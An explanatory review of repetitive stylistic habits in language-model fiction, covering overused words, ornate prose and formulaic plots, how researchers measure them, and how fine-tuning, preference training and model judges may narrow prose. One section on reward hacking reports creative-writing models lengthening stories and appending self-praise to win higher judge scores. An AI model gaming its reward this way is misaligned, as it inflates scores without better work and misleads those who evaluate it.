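# Stylistic tics in tuned language models and the gaming of creative-quality judges

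## What the tics are, and how a tuned model is trained and graded

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that produce text one small piece at a time. They repeat the same words, names, sentence patterns, images and plot turns far more often than human writers do, especially in fiction. Each such habit is a tic. The passage below, invented for illustration, contains four kinds of tic.

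> Elara climbed the lighthouse stairs with her grandfather's brass key in her fist. The lamp room shimmered. It wasn't silence that met her there; it was the memory of sound. Grief hung in the air like a cathedral built of salt and unrung bells. On the desk lay a letter in a hand she knew, dated the day he died. "The light was never for the ships," she read, her voice barely above a whisper. "It was for you." Elara wept, and then she smiled, and for the first time in years she lit the lamp.

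*Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) lists the name, the verb "shimmered" and the voice barely above a whisper as overused. The lighthouse comes from *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026), which studies why model stories resemble one another. The sentence about silence follows a stock pattern, denying one thing in order to assert another, and the letter repeats it. The cathedral of salt and bells is purple prose, an image that is grammatical but has no clear meaning. In the plot, a dead man's letter turns up just when it is needed and cures the heroine's grief in two sentences. The scoring guide in *POLARIS* (2026), a project on getting small models to write long stories, lists "tidy resolutions, unearned epiphanies" as faults, along with metaphors that many model-written stories share.

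Each line of the passage would be acceptable on its own, and novelists have used posthumous letters for centuries. A tic exists only as a rate across many texts. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "Okay", which is harmless in one reply but a problem when a model uses it in most of them. A grader who sees one story at a time therefore cannot notice that the heroines of the last thousand stories were also called Elara.

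### The word "slop"

Slop is the colloquial name for text full of tics, though the word covers much else. Merriam-Webster's *2025 Word of the Year* (2025) gives its senses as soft mud in the 1700s, food waste in the 1800s and, later, rubbish in general. Li and Banks (2026), in *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, trace the root to about 1400, to words for dung and slime. They say that posters on the anonymous forum 4chan used "slop" through the 2010s for films and other culture they found lazy and all alike.

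People began applying the word "slop" to AI output with the image generators of 2022, according to The Star's *First came ‘spam’. Now, with AI, we’ve got ‘slop’* (2024), a reprint from the New York Times. Rolling Stone had printed the phrase "AI-generated slop" by 27 January 2024, a use that O'Toole (2024), in *Word*, reported to the American Dialect Society's mailing list. In May 2024, the software developer Simon Willison adopted the term and urged others to use it. Willison (2024), in *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content*, compared it with "spam" and reserved it for material that people generate thoughtlessly and push on others who didn't ask for it.

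All of this concerns quality and nuisance, in pictures and videos as well as prose. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) found no agreed definition of slop, so for *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* they asked 19 people from fields such as writing, linguistics and philosophy to define it. The resulting scheme covers factual error, bias, irrelevance and thin content as well as style, and only two of its entries, repetition and "templatedness", are close to tics. They note that human writing can also read as slop. Paech and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for repetitive phrasing that marks a text as machine-written. A tic in this narrow sense does not show whether the text is true, useful or wanted, and anyone with a large enough sample can count it.

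### Predicting and sampling the next token

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, it might split "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic". Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. The model draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

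Users can adjust the draw, most commonly with temperature, written τ, which divides every logit before the conversion, so that a token with logit *z* gets a probability proportional to *e*^(*z*/τ). *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a fantasy scene that breaks off at "The battle that ensued". At temperature 1, the next token is "was" with a probability of 70.3% and "lasted" with 9.5%, a ratio of about seven to one. At temperature 3, the probabilities are 11.9% and 6.1%, and the ratio falls to its cube root, about two to one. The probability that "was" loses goes mainly to less likely tokens, many of which make no sense in that place, so high temperatures produce more gibberish as well as more variety.

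Min-p sampling, proposed by Nguyen and colleagues, limits the damage by discarding every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's. With the fraction at 0.1 and the temperature at 3, the threshold in the battle scene is 1.19%, so "seemed", at 2.3%, can still be sampled. In a sentence that defines a rainbow by the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something, "light" still has a probability of 34.4%. The threshold rises to 3.44%, and "water", at 3.4%, is narrowly excluded. The rule therefore leaves more choice where many continuations would work than where few would. However, min-p was not designed to prevent tics. Like temperature, it acts on one position in one text, where "Elara" can be a sensible token.

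### From text predictor to assistant

The logits depend on the model's parameters, the numbers that training sets. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts these parameters so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next, over an enormous body of text that is mostly web pages. The resulting model continues text and does little else. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows how the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush, moved on to the governor of Florida, and eventually reached internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant, answered the same prompt in two sentences.

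The difference comes from post-training, which is all the training after pretraining that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model trains on example answers written by people or other models, using the same next-token objective as in pretraining. SFT teaches the model to imitate these answers but gives it no examples of what to avoid.

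Each item of preference data consists of a prompt and two answers, one of which a rater has marked as better. Lambert describes training on this data as largely about style and tastes that are hard to quantify, so it is an obvious place to look for the cause of stylistic tics.

One way to use the pairs is to train a reward model, usually a language model with a small extra layer that gives a whole answer a single quality score. The scores have to fit the raters' choices, and the link between the two is a formula that statisticians know as the Bradley-Terry model. If answer A has score *r*_A and answer B has score *r*_B, then

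$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Suppose one story scores 2 and another scores 1. The difference is 1, and the formula gives 1/(1 + *e*⁻¹), or about 0.73: the higher-scoring story should win 73 comparisons in 100. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same result, since only the difference counts. Training then adjusts the reward model to lower the quantity −log *P* for the answer that the rater chose. In the example that loss is 0.31 if the rater picked the favourite and 1.31 if the rater picked the other story, so surprising verdicts shift the scores most.

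This procedure doesn't record why raters made their choices. Suppose raters pick the more ornate of two stories 60% of the time, but only because the ornate stories happen to have better plots. The reward model can still reduce its loss by giving higher scores to ornate prose, which is far easier to detect than a good plot.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model and trains on the pairs themselves. It puts a different quantity in the place of the score:

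$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Here π(*y*) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer *y*, π_ref(*y*) is the probability under a frozen copy from before the training, and β is a constant. With this expression in the Bradley-Terry formula, the model fits the raters' choices by making the chosen answers more probable, relative to the frozen copy, than the rejected ones.

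### Reinforcement learning, judges and reward hacking

Reinforcement learning trains a model on answers that the model itself produces. The model being trained is called the policy, and each answer sampled from it is a rollout. In the group-based method that Baldo and colleagues describe, the policy produces several rollouts for one prompt, the reward model scores each, and the algorithm subtracts the group's mean from each score. If four stories score 1, 2, 2 and 5, the mean is 2.5 and the differences are −1.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +2.5. An update then makes the last story more probable and the other three less probable. Because the update credits the story as a whole, everything else in it, including the heroine's name, becomes more probable along with the part that earned the score.

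A penalty for drifting away from the starting model usually keeps these updates in check. Lambert derives what a policy would look like if training with such a penalty ran to its ideal end:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

In this formula, β sets the strength of the penalty. If two stories were equally probable before training and one scores half a point higher, the ideal policy with β at 0.1 produces the higher-scoring story *e*⁵, or about 148, times as often as the other. A small difference in score, deserved or not, can therefore lead the policy to almost always favor one story over the other. DPO is a different method of training toward the same ideal policy.

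In mathematics and programming, a checker can often replace the reward model, because an answer is right or wrong and code passes its tests or fails. Short stories have no such check. The alternative is a language-model judge, a general language model prompted to score or compare texts. Lambert reprints a well-known prompt that instructs the model to act as an impartial judge, weigh creativity and depth among other things, ignore length, and finish with a letter for the winner. Developers use judges to produce preference data and supply rewards, and benchmark designers use them to rank finished models. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) groups reward models and judges together as "preference models" for this reason. If both shared an error, the benchmark would give higher scores to a fault that training had introduced.

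Reward hacking occurs when training raises the score it optimizes but doesn't improve, or even harms, the quality that the score is meant to measure. *Writing-Zero* (2025), which applies reinforcement learning to creative writing, describes two forms of it. In one, stories grow longer because length earns points, and in the other, the model adds a paragraph praising its own story. Showing that a model has hacked its reward requires a second, independent measure of quality that stalls or falls while the score rises. Not every tic comes from reward hacking, since a model could pick up a habit from its training text before any of its writing is scored.

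### Three explanations

One explanation for the tics is that reward models and judges give points for surface marks of quality, such as length, ornament or a solemn last line, and training moves the policy toward whatever earns points. Bharadwaj and colleagues argue more generally that preference models favor superficial patterns over the substance people value, and they look for the cause in imbalanced preference data. If this fully explained the tics, adding them to a passage should raise its score, they should become more frequent as scores rise during training, and a better grader should eliminate them.

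A second account holds that imitation training (SFT) and preference training both reduce the variety of a model's prose, whoever does the grading, and that human raters add to the effect because they tend to prefer the familiar. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) reviews the work behind this account. The arithmetic of the half-point edge also suggests this. Training that pushes hard enough toward a grader's favourite story will produce that story repeatedly, and a grader with better taste would only change which story is repeated.

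The habits could also come from the training text. Other language models wrote some of that text, so a tic could pass from one model to the next with no grader involved. Hamilton and Mimno tested this by searching the public training data of the model OLMo 3 for the stock names and settings of model fiction. In the simplest case, where the model just copies its training text, the tics would be about as common in that text as in the model's own stories.

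All three explanations can be partly true. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026), a study of the em dash in model prose, argues that training data creates a tendency and post-training determines how strongly it shows. The balance may vary between tics. A name like Elara almost certainly comes from the training data, whereas the frequent use of images like cathedrals of salt could owe much more to the human or model graders.

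## Overused phrases, ornate prose and formulaic plots, and how they are measured

### Words and phrases

To measure a tic, a researcher counts the same pattern in a large sample of model text and a large sample of human text. Paech and colleagues then divide one frequency by the other:

$$\rho(p) = \frac{f_{\text{LLM}}(p)}{f_{\text{human}}(p)}$$

Here *p* is a word or short phrase, and *f*(*p*) is how often it occurs per word of text. A ratio of 1 means the model uses the pattern as often as people do.

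For the comparison, the model wrote 2,000 stories in response to Reddit prompts. The human frequencies for single words come from wordfreq, a software library that lists how common words are in general English. The human frequencies for phrases come from Reddit stories and old books in Project Gutenberg, a free online library. The program drops small words such as "above" and "a" before it counts phrases, so "her heart hammered against her ribs" becomes "heart hammered ribs".

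In stories by gemma-3-12b, a small open model from Google, "heart hammered ribs" is 1,192 times as frequent as in the human text, "voice trembling slightly" 731 times and "felt profound sense" 550 times. Some single words have even higher ratios, including "stammered" at 2,043, "shimmered" at 2,882, "unsettlingly" at 3,833 and "Elara" at 85,513.

Invented counts can show how a number like the last one arises. Suppose the 2,000 stories total 1.5 million words, and 150 of them each mention a heroine called Elara by name 20 times. That makes 3,000 occurrences, or 2,000 per million words. Suppose also that a human corpus of 43 million words contains the name once, or 0.0233 times per million. The ratio is 2,000 divided by 0.0233, or about 86,000.

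The ratio is that high mostly because "Elara" appears only once in the human corpus. If the corpus had included one more novel, with an Elara whom the narrator names 400 times, the human count would be 401 and the ratio would fall to about 214, with no change in the model's stories. The ratio is therefore good evidence that gemma-3-12b overuses the name, but its size is a poor guide to how often a reader will meet it. Names are an extreme case, and Mozo Quesada and colleagues study only names. When the human count is zero, the ratio is undefined, and Paech and colleagues handle such patterns separately. Their settings for a list of 2,000 overused patterns in gemma-3-12b reserve 480 places for words and phrases that never occur in the human text.

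The ratios also depend on the baseline. Wordfreq covers general English, where "stammered" is rare, so the word would have a high ratio in most human novels too. Part of its ratio of 2,043 is therefore due to genre. The phrase ratios are less affected by genre because their baseline includes a lot of fiction, although modern idioms will be rare in the Gutenberg books because those books are old.

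Raw counts are a useful check because very high ones can reveal a problem even without a baseline. One version of Mistral Small, a model from the French company Mistral, produced "eyes never leaving" 102 times in response to 96 prompts, and "voice barely whisper" 62 times.

Paech and colleagues also compared 67 models with each other. For each one, they listed the 120 most over-represented words, the top 40 two-word phrases and the top 40 three-word phrases. They excluded any word or phrase that appeared in responses to fewer than three prompts, so that a name from one long story would not make the list. "Flickered" is on the lists of 66 models, and "voice barely whisper" is on the lists of 46. "Containment" and "addendum" are each on at least 50 lists, which looks more like an effect of the prompts than a habit of style. Most of the human writers were not answering the same prompts, so differences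 in subject matter can affect the ratios.

They then measured how differently each pair of models ranked the same patterns, and used a clustering program to group the most similar models into a tree. Models from the same family ended up closer together than models from different families. This is compatible with all three explanations for the tics, since models from one developer usually share training text as well as graders. The words that nearly all the models overuse are more informative, because one company's reward model cannot explain why 66 models overuse "flickered" unless the other companies' models learned from that company's output.

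### "Not this but that"

The sentence pattern "It's not X, it's Y" requires another kind of detector because its words vary. Paech and colleagues use regular expressions, search formulas that describe the form of a text. These match a negation such as "wasn't" or "not just", then up to about a hundred characters, then a punctuation mark and a word like "it" or "they". Some models use the pattern up to 6.3 times as often as human writers do.

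A ratio of 6.3 is far smaller than 1,192, but readers may well notice it more because people already use the pattern fairly often. In *Artificial Epanorthosis*, Boggia (2026) found the pattern and its close variants 7.5 times per 10,000 words in Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction. At 6.3 times that rate, a model would use them about once every 210 words, or more than once a page.

Epanorthosis is the classical term for correcting one's own words. Cicero did it when he attacked Catiline before the Roman Senate: "Yet this man lives. Lives? Nay, he even comes into the Senate." The correction adds a shocking fact. Boggia's example of the machine version is "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation". Nobody had said it was a course, and the second sentence adds only grandeur.

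To find out how common the figure is, Boggia had three sizes of Anthropic's Claude (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus) write short texts in several genres, from prompts that didn't mention rhetoric. The human texts included Wikipedia articles, answers from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, and speeches by Lincoln and Jefferson. The rates below are per 10,000 words. The last column, *p*, is the probability of a gap at least that large if the labels "human" and "model" were assigned at random.

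| Genre | Human | Claude | Ratio | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia articles | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.00 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.89 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 | 2.2 | 0.28 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| Informal questions and answers | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Argument | 17.2 | 22.0 | 1.3 | 0.37 |
| Oratory | 14.9 | 33.5 | 2.2 | 0.03 |

Claude overuses the figure in speeches and underuses it in informal answers, where people correct themselves freely. The excess in speeches comes from the larger models, with Sonnet at 37 and Opus at 46, while Haiku is at the human rate. With seven comparisons, chance alone will often produce a *p* near 0.05, so the usual correction requires a value below about 0.007, and neither result meets it. Boggia reasonably calls them suggestive and points out that the human speeches are mostly from the nineteenth century.

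The detector is a bigger worry. Boggia tested an Italian version of it on 206 short passages that two people had labelled by hand. Real self-corrections made up 82% of the detector's hits in the model-written passages but only 17% in the human ones, because people use the same words for plain contrasts, as in "not on Monday but on Tuesday". If the English detector made mistakes at the same rates, the true figures for fiction would be about 1.3 for Conan Doyle and 3.4 for Claude. Claude would then use self-corrections 2.6 times as often as Conan Doyle in fiction, and the shortage in informal answers would mostly disappear. This calculation is rough, because it ignores the cases that the detector missed, the Italian test included just 26 model-written passages, and the English detector had no test of its own. Still, such errors could reverse the result for fiction, so the table does not really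 contradict the much higher rates that Paech and colleagues found in other models.

Boggia also tried to reduce the figure, this time in Italian, where the human rates are about 14 per 10,000 words for speeches and 12 for argument. The simplest attempt was a one-line instruction to Claude to write affirmatively. It cut the rate in speeches from 39.6 to 10.9 and in argument from 56.9 to 17.2, both close to the human level. The rate in advertising copy fell less, from 32.3 to 16.8, and that drop could be due to chance. Two other methods worked on the model's output. Keeping the best of six drafts cut the rate by about two thirds, and having a model rewrite the draft removed the figure entirely.

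The training experiments used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with an adapter, a set of extra parameters added to the frozen original ones that can be applied at any strength. DPO on 570 pairs, each with an emphatic and a plain version of the same content, raised the rate slightly, from 60.3 to 68.9, although the model had learned to tell the two versions apart. Supervised fine-tuning on 797 plain answers cut the rate from 75.4 to 1.7.

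Human speeches contain some "not this but that" constructions, so a rate near zero is also unnatural. Boggia therefore argues for matching the human rate in each genre, and tried to do so by reducing the adapter's strength. At three quarters of full strength, the rate in argument was 12.3, almost exactly the human rate. But the rate in speeches had already dropped to zero at half strength, and at a quarter strength the rate in advertising copy rose from 68.5 to 96.0. These are averages over a handful of prompts, and nobody measured whether the adapter changed the texts' content.

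Boggia mainly blames preference training for the habit, reasoning that raters like answers that sound confident. That is plausible, but all the models in the study had already been through post-training, so only a comparison with their untuned versions could show when the habit appeared.

### Habits that change between versions

Any list of tics goes out of date. In July 2026, The Economist compared its own articles with versions that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok wrote from short summaries, without web access. Hindustan Times syndicated the study as *How to spot AI writing*. The full corpus contained 55,940 sentences and 1.2 million words. Because The Economist has a strong house style, its journalists also compared the chatbots' texts with American newspapers and with popular novels from 1950 to 2022.

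Most of the well-known signs of chatbot writing had disappeared. The chatbots no longer used "delve" and used "tapestry" less often, but they now favored words like "significant", "increasingly" and "consequences". Only Claude still used more em dashes than the human writers. ChatGPT used noticeably fewer than the humans or any other chatbot in the study, although an older version had used one in almost every sentence.

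Other habits remained. ChatGPT and Claude used more stock devices ("not X but Y", "not only but also", groups of three) per 1,000 sentences than people did. All four models wrote long sentences with few commas and hardly any parentheses, and the word they overused most was "and". The over-representation ratio could not have shown this, because about one word in 40 of ordinary English is "and", so even a text containing only that word would have a ratio of just 40. Ranking words by surplus occurrences instead of by ratio gives a very different list of tics.

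The study covers only journalism and tested unnamed versions of four products at one point in time, so it doesn't show whether the name "Elara" has disappeared as "delve" has. The pattern of what disappeared suggests that developers may have targeted the tics that were easiest to name and count. They had heard complaints about "delve" and the em dash for years, whereas a preference for long sentences and abstract nouns is harder to name.

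### Ornate prose

Word counts do little to measure purple prose, which can combine ordinary words in ways that occur only once. The best-known analysis of it is a close reading by the blogger nostalgebraist, whose essay "Hydrogen Jukeboxes" examines the fiction of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The title is a phrase from the poet Allen Ginsberg that puts two unrelated nouns side by side. The essay's main term, "eyeball kick", also comes from Ginsberg, and Astral Codex Ten's *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes* explains it as a flashy move that catches and dazzles the reader at once. On this account, part of the problem was that R1 tried hard to write well and so packed its stories with such moves.

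Astral Codex Ten quotes examples from R1 and from an experimental OpenAI model for fiction. One quoted sentence describes the story it appears in. It begins "There is a prompt like a spell", gives the prompt (a request for a story about AI and grief), and describes the rest as scaffolding: "protagonists cut from whole cloth, emotions dyed and draped over sentences".

Some of this is skilful. To make something up "out of whole cloth" is an old idiom for lying, so it suits invented characters, and dyeing and draping continue the image of cloth. But the sentence has already used a spell and a building site, which are unrelated to cloth or to each other. The last image is also hard to follow. If the emotions lie on top of the sentences like a curtain, it is unclear what the sentences themselves are about, or what it would mean to dye a feeling. A plain version would say almost as much: "Someone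 asked for a sad story about AI, so the people and feelings in it are invented."

Another test is to swap the image for a different one, which in a good metaphor would change what the reader learns. The emotions could be "spun and stitched" into the sentences, or "poured and set", and the meaning would stay the same.

The examples also include "the jar of Sam's laughter". Phrases like this take something that cannot be held, such as a sound or a mood, and put it in a container or make it out of a material, as in a cathedral of grief built from salt. The wording is new each time, so a phrase counter misses it, but a reader who has met twenty of these phrases will recognize the next. Seen only once, such a line can pass for daring, and not just with human readers. The German researcher Christoph Heilig found that GPT models often give high ratings to pseudo-literary nonsense, according to The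 Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026).

Figures of speech can be counted once a person or program has labeled them. *Dark & Stormy* (2025) does this for the Bulwer-Lytton Fiction Contest, in which people compete to write the worst opening sentence of an imaginary novel. Simile appears in 78% of the human entries in the contest's purple prose category. Several models that imitated the contest entries used even more simile, metaphor and onomatopoeia than the human writers, who were being ornate on purpose. Because these are parodies, the result is not direct evidence about ordinary stories.

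### Plots

Stories can share a plot without sharing any wording. Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *Echoes in AI* with "Give It Up", a very short story by Franz Kafka in which a lost man asks a policeman the way to the station, and the policeman tells him to give it up and turns his back. The researchers gave GPT-4 the beginning and had it write 100 endings. None resembled Kafka's. In 50 of them the policeman tells the man to take the second left, in 18 he says the second right, and 16 use a bakery as a landmark.

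To measure this in general, Xu and colleagues cut a story into segments of 30 or 50 words. At each cut, a model reads the story so far and writes 20 alternative continuations. GPT-4 then checks every continuation for an event like the one in a given later segment, ignoring names and small details. The share of continuations that contain such an event is the echo rate *p*_(i,j), where *i* is the segment and *j* the number of segments that the model had read. The score of segment *i*, called Sui Generis after the Latin for "of its own kind", is a weighted average:

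$$SG_i = \frac{-\sum_{j=1}^{i-1} \lambda^{j} \log p_{i,j}}{\sum_{j=1}^{i-1} \lambda^{j}}$$

The negative logarithm gives rare events high scores. An event that appears in half of the continuations contributes 0.69, and one that appears in one in 20 contributes 3.00. The constant λ is 0.9, so early cuts count for more. An event that the model generates from the first two segments is more of a default than one it generates from eight, when the story has narrowed the choices.

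In one human-written story, people in an apartment building find notes reading "DUCK!" under their doors. The passage in which the crowd in the corridor asks why anyone should care scores 3.00. The ending, in which the last neighbour holds up a note that reads "Goose", scores 13.82. This is the natural logarithm of a million, which suggests that the program assigns a probability of one in a million to an event with no echoes. If so, the method has the same weakness as the ratio for "Elara", because a single echo in 20 tries can lower the contribution from 13.82 to 3.00.

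Xu and colleagues encountered this when they built one story piece by piece, having GPT-4 write 100 candidates for each piece and keeping the one with the highest score. The story's score matched the human level when measured with 20 continuations per cut, but with 100 it was 6.4 points below the score of the human story for the same prompt.

Across 100 short stories and television plots, the human versions scored well above those of GPT-4 and the open model LLaMA-3. Rewording a story hardly affected its score. The scores correlated moderately (0.55) with how surprising four readers found each segment. The score was never meant to sort human stories from machine ones, so there is no accuracy figure.

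LLaMA-3 and GPT-4, though made by different companies, share most of their plot habits. Scoring LLaMA-3's stories against GPT-4's continuations instead of its own raised the scores by only 0.6 points for the television plots and 1.6 for the short stories, compared with a gap of more than 6 points to the human versions. Most of that gap therefore can't be explained by a model's stories resembling its own continuations. Human stories might still resemble each other just as much, but nobody collected 20 human endings for each prompt to test this.

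Both models are now old. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) studied five newer ones: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. Because wording changes so fast, it tested whether a program could recognize machine fiction from its storytelling alone. The researchers started with 10,272 published short stories by people. A model inferred a writing prompt from each story, and the five models wrote their own stories to the same prompts. The corpus contains 61,608 stories, averaging almost 4,800 words.

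A model, GPT-5.1, also produced the list of what to look for. It summarized 600 stories in a fixed format, with entries such as characters, events and timeline, and compared the six versions of each prompt. It used these comparisons to propose multiple-choice questions, such as how explicitly a story states its moral or how often it jumps in time. After merging duplicates, Russell and colleagues had 304 questions, which they call narrative features, although 47 concern style. Gemini 3 Flash then answered every question for every story. Its answers agreed closely with those of human readers on a sample of 240.

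Finally, a standard machine-learning program learned to tell human stories from machine ones by the answers. Using only the 257 features unrelated to style, it reached a macro-F1 of 93.2%. F1 combines the share of a program's labels that are right with the share of cases it finds, and macro-F1 is the average for human and machine stories. It is stricter than plain accuracy here because five out of six stories are by machines. A program that always answered "machine" would be right 83% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 45%. Adding the style features raised the result to 96.0%, while style alone gave 85.8%. Programs that read the text itself did better, at up to 99.9%, but the 93.2% result shows that machine stories differ from human ones in plot as well as style.

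Some of the differences are as follows.

| Feature | Human stories | Model stories |
|---|---|---|
| Narrator explains the theme | 52% | 77% |
| No subplots | 57% | 79% |
| The protagonist's choices bring about the resolution | 46% | 69% |
| The ending turns on inner understanding or acceptance | 27% | 47% |
| Emotion appears as a bodily sensation | 38% | 81% |
| The protagonist is morally ambivalent | 59% | 38% |
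| The narrator addresses the reader | 28% | 7% |

The finding on bodily sensations fits the phrase counts well, since a heart hammering against ribs conveys fear without naming it. But the gaps between models and people are much smaller for these features than for individual words. Models explain the theme 1.5 times as often as people do, but more than half of the human stories explain it too, and no single feature is enough to identify a story as a model's.

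Together, the features can distinguish model stories from human ones, because small differences multiply. The first five rows have ratios of 1.48, 1.39, 1.50, 1.74 and 2.13. If these features were independent, a story with all five would be about 11 times as likely to come from a model as from a human, given equal numbers of each. The real figure is likely to be lower because the features surely aren't independent. A story with no subplots, for example, probably also has a tidier ending. But Russell and colleagues have 257 features, and even the 30 most reliable give a macro-F1 of 84.8%.

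The tidiness may be recent. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4 and LLaMA-3 tended to rush to a conclusion and leave the suspenseful parts unresolved, whereas 2026 models leave less unresolved than people do. That could be some improvement, but the newer stories are also several times as long, which leaves more room to resolve the plot.

The models also resemble one another. Across all the features, the average human story is 1.6 times as far from the models' averages as those averages are from each other. The program correctly picked a story's author from the six candidates 68.4% of the time, and it most often confused Gemini and DeepSeek. The models have individual habits too. GPT-5.4 uses gossip to move the plot in 64% of its stories, events in Claude's stories escalate less than in anyone else's, and 88% of Gemini's settings are bleak and oppressive. Kimi has so few peculiarities that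 it sits in the middle of the group.

Russell and colleagues also found that human stories are more varied. This is less surprising than it sounds, because many authors wrote the human stories, while a single model wrote each of the other sets. A novelist who wrote 10,000 stories would also repeat things. The comparison is still the right one for someone who reads a lot of machine fiction, since a few models now write what many authors would have written.

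The shared prompts are a more serious complication. If a prompt describes a funeral in a small town, it settles part of the setting and mood in advance, and five models that follow it closely will look alike for that reason. The human author wasn't constrained by the prompt, which was derived from the author's story. *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (2026) reanalyzes the same corpus, separating the features that a prompt affects from the rest and comparing some of StoryScope's answers with a fresh coding by hand. Some resemblance between the models remains even against a baseline that accounts for the prompts. The paper also warns against reading too much into labels like "perspective", which cover only part of what literary theorists mean by those terms.

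In a final experiment, Russell and colleagues had Gemini edit 278 of its own stories to remove clichés, purple prose and other surface faults, guided by 25 examples from professional writers. The plots remained almost as recognizable as before. The program that uses only storytelling features had a macro-F1 of 95.5% on these stories before the edit and 93.9% afterwards.

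## How fine-tuning and human preferences narrow a model's prose

To find out when a habit appeared, researchers need versions of the same model from before post-training and after each stage of it, and few developers publish them. The Allen Institute for AI does so for OLMo 3. This allowed Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) to follow the model's loss of variety step by step in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*

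### The stage at which variety disappears

The study compared 13 versions of OLMo 3, all trained from one pretrained model along three routes. The Think route trains the model to reason at length before it answers. Its roughly 2.3 million SFT examples came from only two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct route trains the model to answer directly, using about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. Both routes then use DPO, followed by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. The third route, RL-Zero, skips SFT and DPO and applies reinforcement learning to the pretrained model.

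Each version answered every prompt 16 times, on 15 tasks ranging from arithmetic to fiction. The main measure of variety uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate program computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The further apart the 16 lists are on average, the more varied the answers. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the pretrained model's variety.

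| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) causes the largest loss of variety on both of the usual training routes. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, found something similar in short stories by two other model families. The stories became easier for an outside model to predict, and almost all of that change happened during SFT.

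The model in the Instruct row started its SFT from the Think model after SFT, rather than from the pretrained model. The Think model had only 38% of the original variety left, and another round of SFT, on the broader examples, raised the figure to 62%. Imitation training can therefore increase variety as well as reduce it, depending on what the model imitates. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) supports this. It finds that some models are more varied than the text they are supposed to match, and that SFT can bring models closer to that text whether they start with too much variety or too little.

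Kirk and colleagues found in 2024 that preference training made a model's answers more alike, both within a prompt and across prompts. In OLMo 3, the size of this effect depends on how much variety is left to remove, so the shares of the loss due to SFT and DPO are not fixed. DPO reduced variety by 23 points in the Instruct model but only 4 in the Think model, and both finished with about a third of the original variety.

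For fiction, Karouzos and colleagues also report an effective number of different stories, which would be 1 if all 16 were the same and 16 if they had nothing in common. It fell from 6.9 in the pretrained model to about 2.6 in the finished Think and Instruct models. But the Think model's score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, so it was telling much the same story in different words. This fits the evidence on plots better than the evidence on phrases. However, these scores compare answers to a single prompt, so they reveal little about a phrase that appears once in every story the model writes.

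GPT-4.1-mini judged the narrower models' stories better than the pretrained model's in more than 97% of comparisons. RL-Zero kept nearly all of its variety in fiction but won only about half of its comparisons. None of its rewards concerned stories, so its training neither improved them nor made them more alike.

Graders could still be an indirect cause of the narrowing seen after SFT. The models that wrote the examples had been through post-training of their own, and if graders had narrowed their prose, OLMo 3 could have inherited the result by imitation. The Think and Instruct examples also differ in more than the number of sources, and nobody trained two versions that differed only in the number of sources.

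### Whether raters like the overused words

"Delve" became the best-known word of the early chatbots, and many people suspected that human raters were the reason. Juzek and Ward examined this and other possible causes in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024). According to Boggia's summary, they found no evidence that the model's architecture, the sampling method or the raw training text was responsible, and they left the role of human feedback open.

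Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, looked at human feedback directly. They cut 9,853 abstracts of medical papers from 2020 in half and had two versions of a small Llama model from Meta continue each first half. The Base version had only been pretrained, while the Instruct version had also had post-training, including DPO. The verb "underscore" rose from 4.3 occurrences per million words in Base's output to 124.9 in Instruct's, and "nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4. The 0.6 represents only one or two occurrences, so the exact size of that increase means little, but the overall pattern is solid. Instruct used 814 words significantly more than Base did, and 813 of them were also more frequent in its output than in the real second halves.

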